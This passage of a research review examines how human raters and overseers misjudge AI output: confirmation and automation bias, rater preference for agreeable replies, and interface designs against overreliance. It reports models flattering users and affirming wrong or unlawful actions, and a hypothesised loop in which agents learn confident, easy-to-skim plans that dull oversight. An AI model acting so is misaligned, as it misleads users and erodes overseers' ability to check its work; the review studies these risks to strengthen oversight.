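Raters often have to judge answers on subjects they do not know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered alone, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot.

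Half of the participants had also read arguments that the chatbot wrote for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on questions that the chatbot had got wrong, according to an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind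 it.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not prove it. Only ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. The wrong answers may have been hard to disprove. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. For every wrong answer, subject experts thought that at least one of these questions could lead a layperson to the truth. But the list did not help, as its recipients scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others.

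Other raters check labels that an AI system has already filled in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' characteristics.

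Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more careful, and a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Bonuses and warnings about bias will not help raters catch the second kind of error if they do not understand the rules.

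Tiredness and distress could also bias ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. As an illustration, if a fifth of ratings came from strained raters, and strain raised their preference for such a reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would rise by three points. In the table above, a rise from 50% to 53% takes the model from 50% to 77%. Most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and little comes from people who compare replies. A human-factors researcher could begin by using records that many developers already have to check whether raters' choices drift during a shift.

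### Whether raters and users prefer agreement

The participants in these experiments were looking for the right answer. Raters who compare replies choose the one they prefer, so flattery can influence their judgments more easily.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people preferred agreeable replies in three collections of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user. In the HH-RLHF collection, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter.

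That conclusion is fair, but small gaps can still matter after amplification. Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, above the 55% in the worked example. Much of this may be harmless, since an agreeable reply can also be correct or better written. Agreement with users who are wrong is more worrying. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters there slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Raters do not seem to prefer flattery consistently, but training on some collections would reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections to test this.

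*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model as both more capable and more honest.

A more accurate assistant can lose approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree. On neutral questions, all versions scored between 53% and 54%.

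The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and rate it out of five. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the uninstructed model averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the uninstructed model, perhaps because that model already agreed so readily. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the version they used had no detectable effect on the quality of the final email.

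These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. A human-factors researcher could separate these effects by testing warm and cool versions of the same correction. If people rated the warm version well, developers would not have to choose between accuracy and approval.

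Better ratings would not eliminate sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

### The oversight feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. It begins with approval fatigue, when a tired overseer approves plans after a quick glance. The developer trains the next model on those approvals. That model learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, so the overseer scrutinises them even less.

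The loop depends on overseers approving some plans more readily because of how the plans are written. Inattention alone would not drive it. If an overseer approved everything, the approvals would not distinguish between plans, so training on them would push the model in no particular direction.

The strongest evidence is for the overseer's loss of attention, and it comes from laboratory studies of vigilance and newer accounts from programmers who supervise coding agents. Some evidence also suggests that presentation sways people. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, but those studies do not show that tiredness makes the effect stronger. Tests by Shapira and colleagues support the idea that selecting for high rewards produces more of whatever the rewards favour, but the tests covered agreement with the user, not plans that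 are easy to skim.

There is less public evidence on whether approvals feed into training. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate agents by the tasks they complete and by how often users disapprove, but companies don't necessarily use these measures as training rewards. Training on user feedback has gone wrong before, as in the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. To test the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to follow overseers and models through several rounds of training.

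A developer could break the loop without waiting for such a study. Human-factors researchers could plant errors in an agent's work, as in the pharmacists' test. If an overseer misses several in an afternoon, the developer should leave that afternoon's approvals out of the training data, and the employer should offer a break or a change of task. Researchers could also check whether an agent's summaries become shorter and more confidently worded as its overseers tire. As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse the results to judge staff. Overseers will have less reason to game the checks if the results affect only the training data and their rest breaks.

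### Changing how people give ratings

**Question wording.** The three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined put raters in different roles. HH-RLHF asked paid workers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena let members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, had the smallest preference for agreement. The wording and the role may explain this, but the collections also differ in raters and topics. A human-factors researcher could test the effect of wording by giving similar raters the same pairs of replies and randomly assigning the question. One version could ask which reply the rater likes better, and another could ask which contains fewer errors.

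If people favour replies that match their own beliefs, it also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters will favour sycophantic replies more when they judge replies to their own prompts. A developer could easily test this by having raters swap half of their prompts.

The design of a question also determines how much effort each answer takes. Beck's participants could avoid typing by accepting a suggestion. If every participant had to type the figure from the table, whether or not it matched the suggestion, accepting would no longer be easier than correcting. This would slow the work, so a developer might reserve it for labels where a missed error would be serious.

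Raters who see a polished reply first may anchor on it, and knowing which reply the model prefers can have the same effect. For factual questions, raters could look up the correct answer before they see either reply. They could also check the facts without seeing the user's opinion, then read the full conversation to judge tone and relevance. Developers should show each reply first in half of the comparisons, because raters may favour one position on the screen. Naveed and Fain took a similar precaution by having an AI grader judge each pair of replies in both orders. A human-factors researcher would measure how much each change improves the judgments, since looking up every answer takes far more work than shuffling the replies.

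**Selection and training of raters.** Beck's team recommends recruiting a varied group of raters and measuring their attitudes to AI. People who distrust AI were more accurate in Beck's experiment, but they also rejected more correct suggestions, so hiring only sceptics could push a model toward needless objections. Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had completed an attitude survey a week earlier. The rest performed much like the people who favoured AI, so ordinary recruitment may well bring in raters who trust it too much.

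General ability tests are a poor way to choose raters. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, numeracy correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.25). In the second, two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. A trial on the actual task would reveal such differences. Human-factors researchers would then study how the best people work and build the training around the errors that others miss, such as those involving the reporting rules in Beck's task.

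Raters can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement, which developers often treat as a sign of quality, can overstate their accuracy. This can happen when several raters see the same AI suggestion. A better check is to mix in pairs of replies where experts already know which one is right, including some where the wrong reply flatters the user. The developer can then calculate how often raters choose flattery over accuracy.

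This check needs about 1,050 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Judgments from colleagues who share a manager, a schedule and a set of instructions are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. With the same team size and correlation, the check would need about 22,000 judgments. Nobody has measured the true correlation among preference raters. A researcher comparing two sets of instructions can avoid most of the problem by trying both within every team, so that whatever a team shares affects both equally.

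If the check finds a bias, developers can give more weight to comparisons in which raters preferred a justified correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend first examining the data separately for valid and invalid claims. Cutting the reward for agreement in both cases would teach the model to argue with users who are right.

### AI raters

AI raters do not tire and cost less per judgment than human raters. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or models, because such feedback could avoid the biases of human raters.

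But AI raters can inherit these biases, since they learned from human writing and often from human ratings. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, the AI model Gemma chose between replies using Claude's constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each of a list of behaviours. The weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that Gemma tended to favour sycophantic replies despite the constitution's guidance.

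This kind of reward model at least makes the problem visible. The researchers fitted another version that did not allow negative weights for good behaviours or positive weights for bad ones. Penalising sycophancy made the ratings less sensitive to whether the user claimed to like or dislike a piece of work. The remedy depends on someone listing the right behaviours and correctly deciding which are bad. Human-factors researchers could help with both by observing which features of a reply lead people to make mistakes.

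As another correction, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias and keep the model at even odds. Endorsement is hard to detect, because a reply can support a false belief by leaving out the objections to it. Replies that misled real users would be better training examples for a detector than replies that merely contain the words "you're right".

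Instructions for AI raters can also introduce unintended bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used an AI judge with these instructions to train a small model, then compared the results with training that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites, and the difference was still growing. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the risk exists but not how common it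 is.

People who write instructions for AI raters therefore need to test them as carefully as instructions for human raters. They can show the AI rater the same two replies with the user's opinion reversed and see whether its choice changes. Human experts should also judge a random sample of the pairs before they see the AI rater's choices, because otherwise they may simply accept those choices.

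Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their AI grader with human judgments. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, at first independently, and the grader matched the majority on 92% of them. A human-factors researcher would want to know whether the disagreements on the other 8% followed a pattern. Random disagreements would do little harm, but if the grader was too lenient on flattery in most of these cases, a model trained on its scores would learn to flatter.

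## Interface and workflow designs against bias, and what experiments found

Even a model trained on careful ratings will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice. Designers can help through the interface, which controls what a person sees and when, and employers can help through the workflow, which sets who checks what, in which order and for how long.

Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of such countermeasures for AI agents and sorted them into six groups: friction that makes users think, rules about which decisions need a person, monitoring of overseers' behaviour, training, scheduling, and the design of the overseer's job. They proposed two of the monitoring ideas themselves, which are to track whether overseers stop asking for extra information when the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's style shifts as its overseer tires. The rest of the inventory comes from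 earlier research, much of it on simpler systems, so the designs have not necessarily been tested on agents. The table adds a few designs from other experiments.

| Design | Problem it targets | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Anchoring | Experiments; less overreliance |
| Delayed or optional advice | Automation bias, loss of skill | Experiment; less overreliance, effect on skill unknown |
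| Several candidate answers | Fixing on one answer | Large comparison; fewer corrections |
| Task split between person and model | Overload, automation bias | Large comparison; fewer corrections |
| Explanations | Blind acceptance | Experiments; often more acceptance of wrong answers |
| Evidence without a verdict | Anchoring | Fact-checking study; more appropriate reliance |
| Displayed confidence | Too much or too little reliance | Experiments; less effort when the AI is confident |
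| Planted errors | Complacency | Proposal for agents |
| Batch review | Approval fatigue | Proposal for agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue, loss of skill | Proposal for agents, based on older vigilance research |
| Training and warnings | Automation bias | Experiments; mixed results |

### Answering first and delaying advice

A radiologist who writes down "no fracture" before opening the software's reading cannot have anchored on that reading. Such notes also make it possible to track how often the radiologist and the software disagree, and which of them is right. A second design delays the advice, in the hope that the person will use the time to examine the case. A third hides the advice until the person asks for it. Mitchell and colleagues favour giving users this choice, because people who can still work without the advice keep their skills in practice.

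*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people, comparing them with two simple ways of explaining the AI's advice and with no AI. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although people who avoid it may need the safeguard most.

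A hospital can require its staff to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, even if they dislike doing so, but a chatbot company has a reason to drop the step because its users can leave. Designers could reserve such steps for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Buçinca and colleagues left it to later research to determine how much friction to add, and when.

Researchers have since made it routine for people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, but an experiment in which everyone does this cannot measure its effect. Answering first protects people from anchoring on the AI's suggestion, but it may introduce another bias, because people can become attached to an answer once they have given it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 quiz matches in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the agents alone.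 Players missed a correct AI suggestion (under-reliance) in 3.7% of opportunities and accepted a misleading one in 1.5%. But when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's own wrong first answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 60.7%.

Another way to preserve an independent judgment is to withhold the AI's advice from one of two people. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* proposes that journals give an AI assessment of a manuscript to only one of its two reviewers. If both read it, they may repeat its mistakes and investigate the same areas. A hospital where two doctors read each scan could do the same without slowing either of them down. This fails if the other reviewer privately consults a similar AI.

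### Several candidates and split tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published the largest collection yet of safety-related tasks for comparing human, AI and joint judgment. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Raters' tasks included checking facts, spotting lies told by AI models, judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe and looking for signs of deception in agents' work. The researchers chose tasks that a screening model got right less than 70% of the time, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. The results therefore describe hard cases rather than everyday use of AI.

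The researchers recruited 416 raters online and collected 35,613 judgments. For each item, they treated the most common answer among three raters as a committee's answer. Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing correctly between their answers every time would have given 78.0% accuracy. People also complemented a model better than a second model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and another model, Gemini.

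The first design showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Seeing alternatives may help a rater notice that the model's top answer is wrong. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to it.

In the second design, Gemini divided each question into parts, answered each part several times and used agreement among its answers to measure its confidence. It filled in the parts it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then combined the answers for the rater to review, or divided the unresolved parts further. This should direct raters' effort to where the model is weakest.

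| Committee accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three candidates, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Split task, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Split task, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet made about 1,370 errors. Unassisted committees answered correctly in about 500 of those cases, but committees that saw Sonnet's candidates did so in only about 280. Where the models were right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidates and by 11.5 with split tasks. These gains offset the losses, so overall scores hardly changed. The results on agents' plans are the most worrying for oversight. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidates and to 84.9% with split tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose, because assisted raters had become more likely to call a plan safe.

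Showing raters alternatives failed even when the right answer was among them. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on the lie-detection task and 16% of the time on a task about which reply better suited a conversation. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. Raters could not see the ranking, so they were not deferring to it. Perhaps Sonnet wrote a more convincing rationale for its top candidate, or people and the model shared misconceptions.

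The split-task design often did not work as intended. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Raters were mostly reviewing the model's work, the job the design was supposed to replace. In earlier work that Shi and colleagues build on, splitting the task helped with factual questions but failed on deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about and nobody was left to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

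Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are "not identified causal effects of assistance". They collected the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters at random. Each design also used a different model, so any difference between the two designs could be due to the choice of Sonnet or Gemini. On one dataset, strict software for reading answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those from the split-task condition. This created most of the split-task design's apparent advantage on that dataset before the researchers fixed the software.

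Even so, the pattern is hard to attribute to recruitment alone. Weaker raters would probably have done worse on both kinds of item, but under both designs the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The direction of the effect is credible, though its size could change in a randomised experiment.

The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both designs raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when different groups should receive different treatment. Candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web for those questions, but the instructions that the researchers inspected did not clearly forbid raters from doing so. Some raters may have relied on the assistant's weak advice when a good search would have served them better.

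Another approach leaves people unassisted and has software choose between their answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 configurations. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The software had too little information to choose well. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

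### Explanations and displayed confidence

In the research that Shi and colleagues review, explanations meant to let people check an answer's reasoning often made them more likely to accept the answer even when it was wrong, particularly when the model was confidently wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that users rarely engage with an explanation's details and that the explanation can itself become an anchor.

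Designers can instead show the evidence and leave out the conclusion. In a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict, because they had to reach their own. However, the model still selected the evidence, and a one-sided selection could mislead people just as a wrong verdict could. A human-factors researcher could test for this by removing the strongest opposing source in some cases and counting how many people notice that it is missing.

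Showing an AI's confidence is meant to tell people when to check more carefully. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person can read less carefully because the AI seems sure and still overrate their own judgment. Most of the underweighting came from this overconfidence rather than from distrust of the AI, so advertising the AI's accuracy would not address the main cause.

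They recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident. This saves effort where people contribute little, but it also means that no one reviews the answers that are confidently wrong, a danger that Shi and colleagues point out. An employer who adopts the policy should still send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases, without telling them which cases those are.

Confidence figures can also be accurate without helping users spot errors. If a model is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every answer, the figure is correct but doesn't show which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues found that adjusting confidence scores to match the models' real accuracy did not necessarily make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the quiz matches, when people and AI disagreed and a player would want to consult the agents' confidence, it was barely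 better than chance at indicating who was right.

### Planted errors, batch review, breaks and rotation

Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, so supervisors can check whether the staff are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing people who oversee AI agents the same way, and giving those who miss planted errors a break or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

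The threshold for stepping in needs some care. If an attentive overseer catches 80% of planted errors and an inattentive one catches 50%, an employer who calls a break after four or more misses in ten planted errors would interrupt the inattentive overseer about 83% of the time and the attentive one about 12% of the time. With one planted error in every 50 actions, ten of them take 500 actions to appear, so the check will reveal lasting inattention but can easily miss a brief lapse.

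One remedy for approval fatigue is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. A programmer would review the whole change to a login page instead of approving 30 separate commands, and could see whether the parts fit together. The agent has already acted by then, so batch review suits work that the programmer can undo. For consequential steps, Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent stop and wait for explicit verification. They would have software handle checks that need no judgment, such as whether a file is in the right format. Bigger batches mean fewer interruptions but more to read at once, and nobody knows how large a batch should be. A researcher could vary the size and measure how many planted errors people catch.

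To reduce fatigue, employers can limit session length, divide long tasks between several people or move staff between tasks. They can also alternate assisted and unassisted versions of the same job, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Older laboratory studies of vigilance support breaks and rotation in general, but employers cannot work out from them how often someone who reads an agent's plans needs a break.

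These measures have a clear advantage over friction when an overseer is tired. If an interface requires an answer to "what evidence would change your mind?" before an approval, a tired overseer may type anything to dismiss the question, whereas a scheduled break helps even if the overseer has not noticed being tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the two and also changing the job so that the overseer does not gain from the approval, as a programmer with a deadline that afternoon would, and has no targets for the amount of work approved.

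### Training, warnings and expertise

Training could also teach users when to trust a particular system. MIT describes an earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar, David Sontag and colleagues in which only half of the trained participants formed an accurate picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Even they were right only 63% of the time, because they did not always follow the rules they had learned.

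Warnings require fewer resources than training. Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with medical scenarios for *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and concluded that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. In one experiment, 93% of the people told about errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. This is weak evidence that they paid closer attention, because people who have been told about errors may be readier to report seeing them. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%), and the difference could be due to chance.

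Professional training may have larger effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Among the rounds in which that advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

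Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still in progress. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%), so a notice about testing may help only people who know how to interpret it.

The comparison does not prove that training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, little better than chance, and so had good reason to listen to advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for skill, but a few practice rounds measure it only roughly.

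They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate people's aversion to AI. The cadets' total of 516 rounds nearly equals the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519), so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

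*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that teachers' expertise did not protect them from bias. In a randomised experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could check the grade. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose student deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, whose student deserved a 2. The researchers also varied whether teachers were told the grade came from a colleague or an AI system.

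When a suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. A regression estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Teachers who thought the AI capable and responsible were more likely to leave a harsh grade unchanged. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most, and a school might well choose such teachers to supervise an AI grader.

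The error that remained under either label matters more in these results than the AI label itself. Keeping the harsh grade would have left a teacher three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it removed only about half of that error on average. Teachers may have anchored on the suggested grade. If so, schools should hide the suggestion until the teacher has graded the work. But no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may come from teachers who disagreed with the researchers' idea of a fair grade.

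### Why the results conflict

The best-known summary of this research is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. MIT Sloan reported that combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed more promise on creative ones. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI alone did better.

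Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Other researchers compare it with the person alone, which is much easier to beat. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data that can support either side. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models from 2024. Across 2,199 answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. But workers using the stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone.

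Kong and colleagues, most of them at MIT, also offer a mathematical explanation of why the same kind of help succeeds on one task and fails on another. They use the term "correlation neglect" for treating opinions based on the same evidence as independent. For example, someone might count two friends' restaurant recommendations as two opinions when both friends are repeating the same review. A person makes this mistake with an AI system if both draw on the same evidence and the person takes the system's agreement as independent confirmation.

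In the model, the person and the AI each hold evidence for a yes-or-no answer. Their capabilities, τ_H and τ_A, measure how informative that evidence is. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and trust, β, is the weight that the person gives to the AI, where 1 is full weight. A person who ignores the overlap adds the two bodies of evidence together and is right with probability

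Φ((τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the strength of the evidence into a probability. The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice and grows with the overlap. Without the AI, the person is right with probability Φ(√(τ_H/2)).

If a person who is right 76% of the time alone gives the AI full weight and already knows 90% of its evidence, the pair beats both of its members only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. The person does better alone if the AI is less accurate than that, and the AI does better alone if it is more accurate. If the overlap is 50%, the pair beats both with any AI up to about 82% accuracy. Kong and colleagues conclude that designers should show the AI's advice when its accuracy is in the range where the pair does best, withhold it below that range and automate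 above it. They also recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, even if the systems' own accuracy stays the same.

Surprisingly, distrust can help, because people who discount the AI also discount the evidence they would otherwise count twice. But under the formula, a person who gives the AI full weight is never more than about 1.4 points less accurate than they would be unaided, so double-counting alone cannot explain a fall as large as the 26 points in Shi and colleagues' factual questions.

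The workers' data can't be used to test the prediction that overlapping advice does harm, because estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and the workers did not ignore the overlap completely. Their main error was giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule would have raised the score with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama it did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

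A study of radiologists provides better evidence of double-counting. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Experts can therefore help a team by contributing information the AI lacks, but can add little if they only look at the same image.

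*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's announcement of the model on Life Science Network, suggests an interface for radiologists whose wrong diagnosis the AI seems to confirm. The interface would show the model's uncertainty and prompt them to seek other sources. But software can detect agreement more easily than error. If a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 62% of yes-or-no cases and be right in about nine out of ten of those. A prompt at every agreement would soon become another alarm for doctors to ignore.

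The difference in stakes is the hardest to allow for, because nearly all of these experiments offered small rewards. The Greek teachers earned €0.50 for charity by completing the survey, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. People might check more carefully when a patient's life depends on the answer. But bonuses made little difference to the raters in the studies by Beck and by Recchia, and real stakes also bring time pressure and fear of blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equal. So an overseer may feel safer letting a wrong recommendation stand than overruling one that could be right.

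Stress can also lead people to reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

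## Ways to organise the joint work

Somebody has to choose among these designs, test them with their intended users and hold back a product that fails the tests. Human-factors researchers know how to run such tests, but AI developers control the model and usually the release date. The table compares six ways for the two professions to work together, and a company can use several at once.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When specialists enter | What they hand over | Known results |
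|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidelines | Product team | Before the project, as authors | General advice | Designers can apply them; effect on users' errors unclear |
| Specialist in each team | Product team | At the start | Daily advice, user tests | Little public evidence |
| Shared specialist group | Product team, unless the group has a veto | When a team asks or a rule requires it | Reviews, rating guides, test results | Better model replies in company tests |
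| Human-systems integration | Programme manager, at fixed reviews | At first concept, staying through operation | Requirements, readiness ratings, monitoring plans | Established in defence, rare in AI |
| Joint experiments | Researchers run the study; the developer decides whether to use it | Before a product exists or after release | Findings about human judgment | Useful findings, slow to reach products |
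| Outside requirements | Lawmakers, regulators and courts | Before sale and after accidents | Evidence of compliance | Too early to tell in the EU |

### Published guidelines

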